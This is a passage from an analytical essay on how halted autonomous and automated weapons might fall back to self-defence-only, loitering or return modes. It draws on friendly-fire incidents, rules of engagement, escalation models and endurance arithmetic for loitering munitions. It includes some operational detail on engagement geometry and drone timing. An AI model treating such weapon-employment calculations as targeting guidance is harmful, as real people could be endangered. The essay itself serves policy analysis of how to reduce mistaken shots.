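"Air defences" suggests missile batteries on the ground, and early rumours blamed a Patriot. But two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18, a fighter with a human pilot, might be responsible. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that the fighter may have been responding to Iranian drones. Unconfirmed video that appears genuine shows a Kuwaiti F/A-18 close to a stricken F-15E. The War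 Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) concludes that the fighter probably fired heat-seeking missiles from behind and within visual range. A former F/A-18 pilot told the outlet that one accidental launch was conceivable but three were not.

The cause is still not public. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire and gives no explanation.

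Some commentators drew conclusions about automation anyway. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) treated a Patriot as probably responsible and connected the incident to fully automated weapons, although it accepted that the cause might never come out. The best available evidence suggests that a pilot pulled a trigger, so the Kuwait incident can't count as a case of a self-defence mode misfiring or of software misidentifying a jet.

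If the reconstruction from the video is right, a strict self-defence rule might even have helped. An aircraft shot from behind is not usually attacking the shooter. A pilot allowed to fire only at aircraft attacking him would have had no grounds to shoot, although a pilot defending Kuwait's bases might have believed he did.

Another case is still under investigation. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what CENTCOM's preliminary assessment called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats, and that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. Like the incidents in the Red Sea and over Kuwait, it happened around the time of real attacks, when switching off self-defence would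 have been most dangerous.

### Real attacks, and the counts nobody has published

Defensive fire has also stopped many real attacks. The Gettysburg's strike group shot down four attackers on the night of the mistake, and USS Gravely's gun stopped a missile about a mile away. *Five minutes of chaos* describes a chart in the Gettysburg investigation that counts more than 200 attempted Houthi attacks on the Navy since October 2023. A fallback that forbade self-defence would have protected the Super Hornets but left the ships exposed to such attacks.

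This reply is stronger when a mistaken shot would kill few people, as a rough calculation shows. The missile attack on USS Stark killed 37 people, and a Super Hornet like the one the Gettysburg destroyed carries two. Suppose that a shot is equally likely to hit the object whatever it is, and that hitting a Super Hornet would kill both airmen. Counting only lives, firing saves more than it takes, on average, if the chance that the object is a missile exceeds 2 in 39, or about 5%. Even a fairly unreliable label could justify that shot. If the object might instead be an airliner carrying 200 people, the chance has to exceed 200 in 237, or about 84%. The same self-defence mode can therefore be reasonable over a closed military area but reckless under a civil air route.

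To apply this, a commander would need to know how often self-defence labels are wrong, and no public source gives the counts. The nearest figures are for Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They destroyed nine Iraqi missiles, according to CENTCOM's spokesperson at the time, and shot down two friendly aircraft, the RAF Tornado ZG710 and, in April, a US Navy F/A-18. Two of the eleven objects they hit, or 18%, were therefore friendly.

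That figure shows the problem was serious, but it isn't an error rate. It leaves out Patriot shots that missed, and it doesn't separate self-defence from other engagements. It is also a poor guide to the risk to a given aircraft, since many thousands of coalition flights passed without incident. The Red Sea figures don't give an error rate either, because an attempted attack is not the same as a shot fired in self-defence, and the 200 attempts involved many ships.

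Near misses are even harder to count. CENTCOM's first statement on the Gettysburg incident mentioned only the jet that the cruiser shot down. Almost a year later, the Navy released the investigation that described the near miss and the third jet, although aircrew accounts had already reached social media. If the first missile had also missed, the incident might never have become public.

A useful record would count every time a weapon labelled a friendly object as an attacker, whether or not anyone fired, along with the friendly objects it tracked and the real attackers it labelled correctly. It would also separate weapons that had recently malfunctioned from those that hadn't, because error rates from normal operation would underestimate the errors of a weapon under a halt.

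### Checking with another sensor

Requiring two sensors to agree before firing is the most direct way to stop one bad label from causing a shot. In the example without the fault, the software labelled 5 friendly aircraft in 1,000 as missiles. If a separate sensor wrongly agrees one time in ten, the expected number of mistaken shots falls from 5 to 0.5. But if half of the errors come from something that makes both sensors wrong, the expected number is 2.75. The drawback is that the second sensor will sometimes miss a real attacker. If it confirms nine real missiles in ten, the weapon will ignore the other one.

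The Gettysburg case shows how hard it is to get independent sources of identification. IFF, the data link, the ship's radar and the radar plane look like four separate sources, but all four had problems that night. The IFF flaw wasn't confined to the cruiser, so another ship with the same software could have got the same wrong result. Someone on the strike group's staff did see friendly markings on the supposed missile, but the cruiser's crew didn't have to consult that information before firing.

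A designer can use the other sensor to confirm or veto a shot. Under a confirmation rule, the weapon fires only if the other sensor also identifies the track as an attacker. Under a veto rule, it fires unless the other sensor identifies the track as friendly. The rules lead to different decisions when the other sensor provides no information. The Patriot battery that shot down ZG710 had no data link, so a confirmation rule would have prevented the shot and a veto rule would have allowed it. But under a confirmation rule, an enemy could stop the weapon from firing by jamming the link.

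An IFF query is a weak second sensor, because a reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. Missiles never reply, but neither do friendly aircraft with broken transponders. If the weapon's own IFF equipment is down, no aircraft will appear to reply, so silence is not evidence of anything. Someone could test for this during a halt by querying a known friendly aircraft, such as the ship's own helicopter. If it doesn't answer, the software should stop treating silence as a sign of an attack.

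After the Tornado accident, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a similar check from the aircraft's side, with a full IFF query and reply between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off. He also wanted a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Neither measure makes a weapon slower to fire at a real missile, but they can't help if the fault is in the weapon, as it was on the Gettysburg.

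Human eyes are an independent sensor too, but they are fallible. The War Zone reports that in 1994 two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq after the F-15 pilots misidentified them by sight, killing 26 people.

### Narrowing what counts as an attack

The British board's criticism of Patriot's broad criteria suggests another fix. After a halt, the weapon could use a shorter threat list, limited to missiles the enemy is known to have in that area. A Tornado descending to land is less likely to match that list than one covering missiles worldwide. The shorter list would have to be written and tested before the halt, because a crew could not safely do this during an attack.

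Shortening the list of threats the weapon may fire at depends on good intelligence. Israel's navy had assessed that there was no missile threat off Lebanon when a missile hit the corvette Hanit in 2006, so a list based on that assessment would have left the missile out. A shorter list also helps less when the enemy does use the weapon that the software confuses with a friendly jet. The Houthis were firing anti-ship cruise missiles at the Gettysburg's strike group, so any sensible list for the Red Sea would have included those missiles.

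The strictest version is to engage only objects that move in ways no aircraft can. Few fighters can fly much faster than 700 metres a second at high altitude, or 400 near sea level, where the air is thicker. A halted weapon could therefore require a target to exceed a speed limit that depends on its altitude, with a margin for measurement error. Air resistance may slow a short-range ballistic missile below that limit before it lands, so the weapon could also accept a target on a path that aircraft don't fly, such as a steep arc that peaks at 22 km, higher than fighters normally go.

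This rule would have protected ZG710 and the Gettysburg's jets. It would also have let through the missiles that hit Stark and Hanit, the one that Gravely's gun destroyed, and the drones that attacked Kuwait's airport, because all of them flew below the speed of sound. The rule is much better suited to a Patriot battery whose main job is to stop ballistic missiles than to a ship.

The table compares these repairs on the two accidents whose causes are public.

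| Repair | ZG710 | Gettysburg's two shots | Real attacks it may let through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another sensor must confirm the attack | Probably prevents the shot | Probably prevents both, if the other sensor is sound | Any that the other sensor misses, or that come while the link is jammed |
| Another sensor can veto the shot | No effect without a data link | Prevents both if the veto arrives in time | Few, unless the other sensor labels an attacker as friendly |
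| Shorter list of known threats | Probably prevents the shot | Probably no effect | Weapons that intelligence didn't expect |
| Only speeds or paths no aircraft could match | Prevents the shot | Prevents both | Subsonic cruise missiles and drones |

Ships could use different repairs for different types of threat. A halted ship might fire automatically at anything too fast to be an aircraft, and require approval from a person or confirmation from another ship for anything slower. This fits the worked example of a ship under attack quite well. The fast missile left at most 18 seconds for a decision and the slow one about 75, so the person would handle the tracks that allow time to check.

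The speed rule still depends on the radar measuring speed correctly. In April 2003 the Patriot system mistook the US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, an error that should have been very hard to make with a jet. If crews suspect that a halted weapon's radar is producing false tracks, a limit on speed or path protects nobody until another radar confirms the first one's measurements.

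## Can defensive engagements be told apart from offensive ones?

Even a weapon with perfect sensors could not obey an order to fire only in self-defence unless someone had defined self-defence for it. "Defensive" can refer to what the weapon shoots at (a missile in flight, a crewed aircraft or a launcher on the ground), whom the shot protects (the firing unit, its neighbours or a whole region) or when the weapon fires (when an attack is under way, imminent or merely possible). These are called the target test, the protection test and the timing test below.

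A destroyer that shoots down a cruise missile seconds before impact passes all three tests. An air raid on a factory that might build missiles next year fails the target and timing tests, even if the government that ordered the raid calls it defence. Most disputes are about engagements between these extremes.

### What the law and the standing rules cover

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of "individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs", meaning that a state may defend itself or help another state under attack. The article governs whether one state may use force against another, and a state that relies on it must report to the Security Council. It gives little help to a crew deciding whether to fire a single shot in a war that has already begun.

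The law on how wars are fought doesn't separate offensive shots from defensive ones. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". An air-defence crew therefore has the same basic duty to spare civilians as a bomber crew, and both may fire at enemy forces that aren't attacking anyone.

American rules of engagement come closer to a usable definition. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of a handbook for US military lawyers, reprints the unclassified part of standing rules that date from 2005. Under these rules, a unit commander may use force in self-defence against either of two things:

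- A **hostile act** is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property the rules designate.
- **Hostile intent** is the threat of imminent force against any of them.

Hostile act and hostile intent both include force meant to stop US forces from carrying out their mission. "Imminent" does "not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", so a commander could find hostile intent in a launcher that would need hours to fire. The commander may also pursue attackers who remain a threat, whether they are still attacking or only threatening to, and may use more force than the attackers did if a decisive response requires it.

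Besides unit self-defence, the rules provide for collective self-defence, which protects foreign forces or civilians and which only the President or the Secretary of Defense can authorise. A halted American battery beside an allied airfield would therefore need authorisation from one of them before it could treat defending the airfield as self-defence.

Together, these rules permit a lot of shooting. Gaston (2017) writes that in conflicts like Afghanistan, most international soldiers who fired did so after an ambush or a bombing, or when a suicide bomber was speeding towards a checkpoint. They typically had authority to fire under self-defence or the rules on hostile acts and hostile intent. An order to fire only in self-defence would have changed little for them.

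The order changes more in a war between armed forces, because it changes the grounds for shooting. Once the proper authority declares an enemy force hostile, US units may attack its members because they belong to that force, whereas in self-defence they may attack only because of what the enemy is doing. Software can judge identity more easily than behaviour. A radar may recognise a type of bomber from its size and speed, but the same bomber could be attacking, returning home or fleeing.

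*Rules of Engagement* describes how soldiers at checkpoints test the intent of approaching drivers. Signs, barricades and warning lasers give drivers several chances to stop, so continuing is some evidence of their purpose. A halted weapon could similarly warn a slow aircraft by radio and watch whether it turned away. An aircraft with a broken radio would fail this check, and a missile would leave no time for it.

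It is also unclear whom self-defence protects when nobody is aboard the weapon. In *Should the best offense ever be a good defense?*, Corn calls the standing self-defence rules "incorrectly built" and treats service members as acting for the state, not independently. The point is stronger for a machine, which has no life to protect. The standing rules oblige commanders to defend their units, which may include drones as well as people. But a commander who read that duty as mainly protecting people could let a halted drone be lost rather than risk a mistaken shot, while it would be much harder to ask a ship's crew to accept the same fate.

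The handbook concedes that the line between offensive and defensive operations may vary with the level of command. A platoon that storms a hill to silence a mortar shelling its battalion is attacking, but the battalion commander could reasonably call the same action defence.

### The local-defence exemption

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 draws a more precise line, although for a different purpose. It exempts certain defensive weapons from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass. Two of the exemptions cover operator-supervised weapons that can use lethal force.

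| Term | Exemption for defending people | Exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervision | An operator can step in and end engagements | The same |
| Target | "Materiel targets" | "Materiel targets" |
| Purpose | Local defence, to intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" | "Defending" the vehicle or vessel |
| What it protects | Installations with personnel, and platforms with personnel on board | Remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operational deployment |
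| Position of the weapon | On the protected platform or elsewhere on a network | Not specified |

The exemption for defending people sets a limit under each test, but each limit is looser than it first appears. "Materiel" means equipment, so the weapon may not select people as its targets. But the term ordinarily includes aircraft and vehicles, and the wording does not exclude crewed ones. "Local" describes what the weapon protects rather than where it stands, because the exemption extends to networked weapons away from the installation. "Intercept" suggests that the attack has started, but a lawyer could argue that an enemy aiming a loaded launcher has already "attempted" an attack.

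The directive doesn't define "local defence", "time-critical" or "saturation". In ordinary military usage, a time-critical attack leaves too little time for normal decisions, and a saturation attack sends more weapons than the defence can handle at once. Waiting for a person is most dangerous in these situations, which helps to explain the exemption.

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles doesn't mention an attack. As it is worded, the developers of a supervised weapon guarding a robot boat could argue that the weapon needed no senior review, even if it might fire at a radar truck on shore that had done nothing yet. The drafters may have thought that "defending" already implied a response to an attack. The 2012 directive exempted only static defence of crewed installations and onboard defence of crewed platforms, so the 2023 revision widened the protection test in particular.

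Exempting a weapon from review does not authorize anyone to fire it. Officials must document that the weapon qualifies for the exemption before formal development and again before fielding, and commanders may not use or modify it outside the exempt uses without approval. This prevents a crew from editing the target list of a ship's gun so that it seeks out launchers. The rule does not similarly restrict a weapon that senior officials have approved for offensive missions. When a crew halts such a weapon and puts it in self-defence-only mode, the original approval still covers offensive use, so the fallback mode needs its own definition of defence.

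### Missiles on the ground in Yemen

American forces gave "self-defence" a broad meaning during the Houthi attacks on Red Sea shipping. On 11 January 2024, US and British forces struck more than 60 targets at 16 locations in Yemen (Henderson, 2024, *US and UK Military Strikes in Yemen and the Jus ad Bellum*). The targets included radars, drone stores and command centres. The United States' *Letter dated 12 January 2024* (2024) invoked Article 51 and cited a series of armed attacks over several months. The United Kingdom's letter (2024) relied on an attack on 9 January, when the Houthis launched more than 20 drones and three anti-ship missiles at ships including the destroyer HMS Diamond.

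Many later strikes hit individual weapons. On 4 February, US forces destroyed an anti-ship cruise missile on land. CENTCOM (2024) described it as "prepared to launch" and an imminent threat to Navy and merchant ships. On 26 February, they destroyed three uncrewed boats and two mobile missiles in Yemen, along with an attack drone over the sea. Seapower's *Feb. 26 Red Sea Update* (2024) carries the official statement, in which the phrase "in self-defense" covers all six. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Launches Strikes Against Houthi Targets in Yemen* carries a similar statement about seven cruise missiles, a ballistic missile launcher and a drone in flight.

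There is a good practical argument for these strikes. A missile on its launcher can't dodge, and destroying it there means a ship doesn't have to rely on shooting it down in the last seconds of its flight. The Houthis had attacked repeatedly and had said they would continue until Israel stopped its campaign in Gaza. Henderson accepts that striking the source of the attacks was arguably proportionate, since shooting down missiles at sea had not ended them.

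But the timing test is hard to apply from outside. Henderson notes that the two governments offered no evidence that the launches were imminent. The Houthis said they were targeting ships linked to Israel, so neither government could be certain that the next missile would be aimed at its own vessels. Most of the merchant ships attacked flew other countries' flags, and Henderson found no sign that those countries had asked for collective defence. The governments also said they wanted to deter future attacks, a broader aim than stopping a particular missile.

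International reactions give some support to distinguishing interception from strikes on land. Lawyers call it "on the spot" self-defence when a warship repels an attack where it happens. According to Henderson, naval operations that kept to immediate responses at sea drew little condemnation, while Iran, Turkey and Russia condemned the strikes on Yemen. The contrast is only moderate, because few other states openly condemned the strikes. UN Security Council Resolution 2722, as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Law of Self-Defense and the U.S. and UK Strikes*, notes states' right "to defend their vessels from attacks", which could mean either kind of response.

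For a halted weapon, how broadly these statements use "self-defence" matters more than whether the strikes were legal. If a programmer copied that usage, a halted drone could fire at a truck in Yemen after deciding by itself that the truck carried a missile ready for launch.

### Radars, guns and a moving zone

Aircraft sometimes defend themselves by firing anti-radiation missiles at the radar that guides missiles towards them. The closest Red Sea example is a US strike on 1 March 2024 against a land-based surface-to-air missile that, according to CENTCOM's *March 01 Red Sea Update* (2024), posed an imminent threat to American aircraft. CENTCOM doesn't say which weapon US forces used.

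A radar that locks on to an aircraft may be about to guide a missile or may only be tracking it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at an American Patriot radar that had locked on to it, damaging the radar but injuring nobody. A halted battery that keeps tracking aircraft also risks being attacked, since it can look to a pilot as if it is about to shoot.

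Autonomous anti-radiation weapons make the protection test especially doubtful. Just Security describes the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to detect and attack radars since the early 1990s and was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. If an air force sends such drones ahead of its bombers, they protect the bombers' crews but also open the way for a raid.

Automatic return fire at artillery is easier to classify as defensive, because the attack has certainly begun. A radar tracks an incoming shell and traces its path back to the gun, and other guns fire at that spot. Suppose each shell flies for 45 seconds and the reply leaves 20 seconds after the enemy's first shot. The reply lands 20 seconds after the enemy's first shell, so it cannot stop that shell, but it may prevent later ones if the enemy crew needs two minutes to pack up and leave.

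When a base returns fire, the target is still a gun with people around it, perhaps parked beside a farmhouse. Some bases instead have rapid-firing guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells. The standing rules would normally treat either response as unit self-defence, but the directive's exemption fits only the guns that shoot down shells, since return fire doesn't intercept anything.

A defended zone can also move. Suppose an armoured column has an air-defence gun that automatically fires at drones within 5 km. The column advances at 10 km an hour, so after three hours the zone covers ground 30 km further into enemy territory. An enemy drone that has spent the afternoon watching over its own troops is now inside the zone. The gun shoots the drone down and protects the column, although the drone came within range only because the column advanced.

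The exemption covers platforms with people on board and doesn't exclude those that are advancing. By contrast, the U.S. Air Force describes a base defence zone as an area around an air base that extends only as far as the base's short-range weapons can reach and has set procedures for friendly aircraft entering or leaving. A halted gun's zone could be fixed to the ground in the same way, but the column would then have to stop or leave the gun's protection.

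| Case | Target test | Protection test | Timing test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise missile flying at a ship | Defensive | Defensive | Defensive |
| Houthi missile on land | Offensive: a weapon not yet launched | Defensive for US ships, disputed for other countries' ships | Disputed: officials called the threat imminent |
| Radar locked on to an aircraft | Offensive: a radar and its crew | Defensive, unless the aircraft is on a raid | Unclear: the lock may not lead to a launch |
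| Gun that has just fired | Offensive: a gun and its crew | Defensive | Defensive against later shells |
| Drone reached by a moving zone | Unclear: it may carry a bomb or only a camera | Defensive, but it protects an advance | Offensive if the drone is only watching |

The protection test excludes the least, because almost any shot in a war protects somebody. A self-defence-only mode defined only by whom it protects would therefore permit most of what a normal mode permits. The target test is much stricter, and software has some chance of checking whether a shot passes it.

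### How protection looks from the other side

An enemy can't see an autonomous weapon's program, so it may not care how carefully the programmer defined defence. The political scientist Robert Jervis examined the underlying problem in a 1978 article on the security dilemma. When one state acquires weapons to protect itself, its neighbour can see the weapons but not the intention behind them, so it arms as well. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and both end up less secure although neither wanted a war.

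Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones. If the two kinds look different, a state can show that it has no plans to attack by buying only the defensive kind. Air defences can support an attack, although they seem defensive because they have to wait for the enemy to come to them. Jervis pointed out that Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel depended on air defences that covered the battlefield. Weapons that protect a retreat can equally protect an advance, as the gun in the armoured column does.

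A self-defence-only mode is even harder to recognise than a type of weapon, because the launcher, the missiles and the radar signal can all be the same as before the halt. A navy could announce the mode, but the enemy would have to believe it, and the announcement would reveal what the weapons would not shoot at.

This objection matters most in a crisis, when neither side has decided to fight and a misunderstanding could start a war. Once a war has begun, the enemy already expects attacks. The halt is meant to stop a suspect weapon from hitting the wrong target, and a self-defence-only mode can do some of that even if it doesn't reassure anyone.

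### What wargames show about speed

Some analysts worry about "flash wars", in which autonomous weapons react to one another so fast that fighting spreads before people can stop it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* raises this concern and describes inadvertent escalation as one possible result. Escalation is accidental if it comes from an event nobody intended, such as a faulty launch, and inadvertent if a side acts deliberately but doesn't expect the other side to see the act as a serious provocation.

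The most relevant experiment is a wargame that the research organisation RAND ran for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and chose how much autonomy to give them. Some used those settings to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game.

The finding comes from one wargame, which can show that an outcome is possible but not how often it would happen. RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends more wargames with other scenarios. The game did not compare a self-defence-only mode with other settings, so it can't show whether the mode would have slowed the escalation. The players' signalling also raises a doubt about fallbacks, because an enemy might take a crew's switch to automatic self-defence as preparation for a fight.

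War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* suggests that AI players escalate in games because of the objectives they are given, not because of a built-in tendency. Its experiments covered three cases with a few runs each, too few to rule out such a tendency. If the objectives are the cause, a weapon's written rules may matter as much as its speed.

### Two halted batteries

Weapons that fire only in self-defence can keep fighting each other if their rules allow return fire. For example, two hypothetical coastal batteries, North and South, are 60 km apart, and both are halted in self-defence-only mode. Each has 12 missiles for striking back, and its rules permit two shots at the opposing launcher for every incoming missile. For simplicity, their interceptors always work.

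North's software mistakes a radar echo for an incoming missile and fires one missile at South, one fewer than its rules allow. The missile flies low at 300 metres a second. With the antenna and missile heights given earlier, it comes into South's view 27.6 km away, 108 seconds after launch. South takes 8 seconds to react, so each reply comes 116 seconds after the shot that provoked it.

| Seconds after the first launch | Battery firing | Missiles fired | Total so far |
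| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | North | 1 | 1 |
| 116 | South | 2 | 3 |
| 232 | North | 4 | 7 |
| 348 | South | 8 | 15 |
| 464 | North | 7, its last | 22 |
| 580 | South | 2, its last | 24 |

One false echo leads to 24 launches in under ten minutes, and the exchange ends only because the missiles run out. Both systems follow their rules exactly after the first mistake. The first shot is accidental escalation, and the replies are inadvertent escalation. If a supervisor took five minutes to intervene, about as long as the delay on USS Gettysburg, seven missiles would already have been launched.

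Whether an exchange ends by itself depends on *k*, the average number of new shots each shot provokes. If *k* is less than 1, each round is smaller on average than the last, and the expected total number of shots is 1 / (1 − *k*). With *k* at 0.5, one mistaken shot leads to an average total of two. If *k* is 1 or more, only ammunition or human intervention limits the exchange. Here *k* is 2, because the rules call for two missiles in reply to each one.

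Now suppose both batteries may engage only missiles flying toward them. North sees the false echo and launches an interceptor, which finds nothing and destroys itself. If interceptors can fly only 30 km, this one could never reach South, and South's software can ignore it if it estimates that range correctly. Even if each side wrongly answered one interceptor in ten with one of its own, an exchange would average about 1.1 shots.

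The real risk would probably lie between these two results. People would notice the exchange, some missiles would get through, and one side might lose its launcher early. The narrower rule also becomes less reliable when opposing ships are within a few kilometres of each other, because an interceptor could then reach the other ship. In both versions, though, the exchange depends more on what the weapon may shoot at than on the word "self-defence".

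### A rule that software can check

The best case for the distinction rests on a rule with three conditions. The target must be a munition in flight, it must be heading for the unit itself, and the weapon must not pursue it. Software can check the last two with geometry, without judging anyone's intentions.

Let **r** be the object's position relative to the unit and **v** its velocity relative to the unit. If neither changes course or speed, the time until the object comes closest is

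*t* = −(**r** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**)

and the distance by which it will miss the unit is

*d* = |**r** + *t***v**|

The weapon may fire if *t* is positive but short and *d* is below a set limit. Once the object has passed, *t* becomes negative and permission ends, which rules out pursuit.

Suppose the weapon may fire only at missiles on course to pass within 500 metres of the unit. A missile 10 km away whose course is 2 degrees off the unit will miss by about 350 metres, so the weapon may fire at it. It may not fire if the course is 5 degrees off, because the missile will then miss by about 870 metres.

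Measurement errors make the rule less reliable at long range. An error of one degree in the missile's course shifts the predicted miss distance by about 480 metres at 27.6 km, but only about 175 metres at 10 km. The ship in the earlier worked example can wait for a better measurement of this missile, because at 10 km it still has about 24 seconds to launch. Against the missile flying at 900 metres a second, the ship would have less than 7 seconds at that range and needs 8 to react. The rule would so need a wider limit at long range, which would let the weapon fire at some objects heading for a neighbour.

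The hard part is still deciding whether the object is a munition. Software misclassified Tornado ZG710 as a missile heading for the battery, so this kind of rule would not have helped without stricter criteria for munitions. Even so, testers could run recorded flights through the rule and count its mistakes. Mistakes in judging hostile intent would be much harder to count, since testers would first have to agree on what each pilot intended.

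The narrow rule gives up a lot of protection because the weapon may not fire at an aircraft preparing to launch a missile. The enemy can keep firing until it runs out of missiles, and the defender has to use scarce interceptors against each one. In the attack on USS Stark, the rule would have allowed the ship's automatic weapons to engage the two missiles but not the jet that fired them.

A ship under this rule can't automatically protect its neighbours, which is a serious loss for an escort such as USS Gettysburg. A designer could let the weapon defend a short list of named ships by applying the same geometric test to each, but each added ship increases the area in which the weapon can mistake friendly aircraft for attackers.

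Some weapons don't fit the rule neatly. An attack drone may circle for an hour before it dives, and until then it isn't heading for anything. A drone built to crash into its target can look the same on radar as one that carries a camera and flies home. Some missiles weave or turn late in flight, so a straight-line prediction can be wrong until the last seconds. An uncrewed boat packed with explosives threatens a ship in much the same way as a missile, but it isn't in flight.

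People can still order any of the shots that the rule excludes, if they have the time and authority. Commanders may come under pressure to widen what the weapon can do automatically, especially against drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a November memo from the US defence secretary tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The memo mainly concerns approvals for buying and fielding such weapons, not halts. The reported instructions don't require a matching record of the friendly aircraft that a delay might save.

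## When do loitering, returning and aborting work?

A halted drone that may not shoot can circle until a person answers, fly home, or abort by crashing or destroying itself. These options work well when the drone has fuel or battery power to spare, can determine its location, and can reach a place where it will harm nobody. Large American drones usually meet these conditions, but a small attack drone over a battlefield where signals are jammed may meet none of them.

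Loitering, returning and aborting suit weapons on their way to attack something much better than they suit air defences. Except for a few types that can wait in the air, an interceptor that circles, leaves or crashes no longer protects anyone.

### Loitering

Loitering leaves the most choices open, because a circling weapon can still attack, return or crash itself. Loitering requires power, a reliable position, and an area of sky or sea where nobody is likely to shoot at the weapon or run into it.

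Weapons differ in how long they can wait. The MQ-9 Reaper, a large, remotely piloted armed drone, can circle for many hours, while a battery-powered loitering munition can do so for only minutes. Most interceptor missiles can't wait at all after launch, because the motor soon burns out and the missile loses speed. An uncrewed boat can stop its engine and drift to save fuel, but a current of 2 km/h will carry it 20 km in ten hours, perhaps into a shipping lane or onto an enemy beach.

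A holding pattern is also predictable, so someone who has watched a drone fly two circuits can guess the third. If halted drones always go to the same holding point, an enemy who can trigger a halt with jamming or decoys can send a drone there and have a missile ready. Slow drones are vulnerable even without a predictable holding point. The Aviationist's *MQ-4 Triton Disappears over Persian Gulf after Squawking Comms Link Loss* (2026) reported on 9 April that US forces had lost at least 16 Reapers during operations in Iran, though that count doesn't show how many were circling at the time.

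Yet a drone's own side needs it to be predictable. *RQ-4—Operations Procedures* (2026), the US Air Force's Air Combat Command manual for the Global Hawk surveillance drone, requires whoever approves a mission plan to consider how predictable the flight path is, first to prevent deaths and second to prevent damage. Planners can make a drone somewhat unpredictable to the enemy but still fairly predictable to its own side by approving several holding areas, varying which one each flight uses, and giving the list to friendly air defences. The list has to reach the people who control the missiles, who might otherwise not know that friendly aircraft are still flying, as happened with USS Gettysburg's crew.

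### How many minutes a munition can wait

The Switchblade 600, made by the American company AV (formerly AeroVironment), is a 15 kg loitering munition with an anti-armour warhead. According to AV's product page, *Switchblade 600*, it cruises at 104 km/h, can fly for at least 40 minutes and can reach targets 40 km away, or about 90 km away with a relay for its data link.

Suppose a crew launches one at a target *d* kilometres away, and a halt takes effect as it arrives. Let *B* be its battery life in minutes (40) and *v* its speed in kilometres a minute (1.73). The munition keeps 2 minutes in reserve for its final approach, either to the target or to a landing place, and circling uses as much power as cruising. Then:

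longest wait before attacking = *B* − *d*/*v* − 2

longest wait before returning = *B* − 2*d*/*v* − 2

The Switchblade 600 is a single-use weapon, so the figures for returning describe an imaginary version that could land.

| Distance to target | Flight out | Longest wait before attacking | Longest wait before returning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 km | 5.8 minutes | 32.2 minutes | 26.5 minutes |
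| 20 km | 11.5 minutes | 26.5 minutes | 14.9 minutes |
| 30 km | 17.3 minutes | 20.7 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| 40 km | 23.1 minutes | 14.9 minutes | It can't get back |

Each extra kilometre to the target shortens the time the munition can wait by about 35 seconds if it then attacks, or about 70 seconds if it returns. Beyond about 33 km, it can't get home even if it turns round as soon as it arrives. A relay extends the link's range but doesn't make the battery last longer. At cruising speed, 40 minutes of flight covers only 69 km, so an attack near the 90 km limit would probably leave no time to wait.

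Real conditions often shorten the time a munition can wait before it has to return. If cold weather cuts battery life by a fifth, the munition can wait 6.9 minutes at 20 km instead of 14.9. A 30 km/h wind that helps the munition on the way out and slows it on the way back reduces the wait at 30 km from 3.4 minutes to about 15 seconds. If the target is a truck driving directly away from the launcher at 40 km/h, a munition that starts following it 20 km out has to turn back after 10.8 minutes.

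The deadlines also put pressure on the officer who decides on re-approval. For the first 15 minutes at 20 km, every option is available. After that the munition can't return, so refusing re-approval means losing it. This gives the officer a reason, unrelated to whether the weapon is sound, to approve a doubtful attack.

A crash site on empty ground helps only if the munition leaves in time. If the site is 5 km from the target, the munition has to leave within about 23.6 minutes, nearly three minutes before its last chance to attack at 26.5 minutes. If the officer refuses after the 23.6-minute mark, the munition won't have enough power to reach the site with its reserve intact. The crew should therefore treat that time as the deadline for an answer.

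### Launching an interceptor early

Some interceptors can land again if they aren't needed. In 2023 the American company Anduril unveiled the Roadrunner, a jet-powered interceptor that takes off and lands vertically. A crew can launch such a weapon before being sure of a target.

Suppose a radar detects an unknown object 20 km away, flying at 50 metres a second towards a base. A town lies in between, so the defenders want to stop the object at least 10 km from the base. It will reach that point in 200 seconds. Their interceptor flies at 150 metres a second and needs 67 seconds to get there. If the interceptor stays on the ground until a person approves the attack, that person has 133 seconds to decide. If it takes off at once and waits near the 10 km line, the person has 200 seconds.

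Suppose nine in ten such objects turn out to be harmless. A crew that always launched early would use up ten single-use interceptors to stop one attacker. With recoverable interceptors, it would use up one, and the other nine would land and refuel.

The interceptor can also carry a camera, which may be more useful during a halt than the extra minute. If the crew has stopped trusting its radar, a close view from the air gives it a separate way to identify the target. The Patriot battery that shot down Tornado ZG710 had no separate way to do this.

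Early launch is hard to reconcile with a halt, though, because launching an armed interceptor arguably begins an engagement. Someone would need to approve the practice beforehand, on condition that the interceptor attacks nothing until a person authorizes it to. The interceptor also needs a clear place to land, which a base under attack may not have. Early launch would not help against the fast missile in the earlier example.

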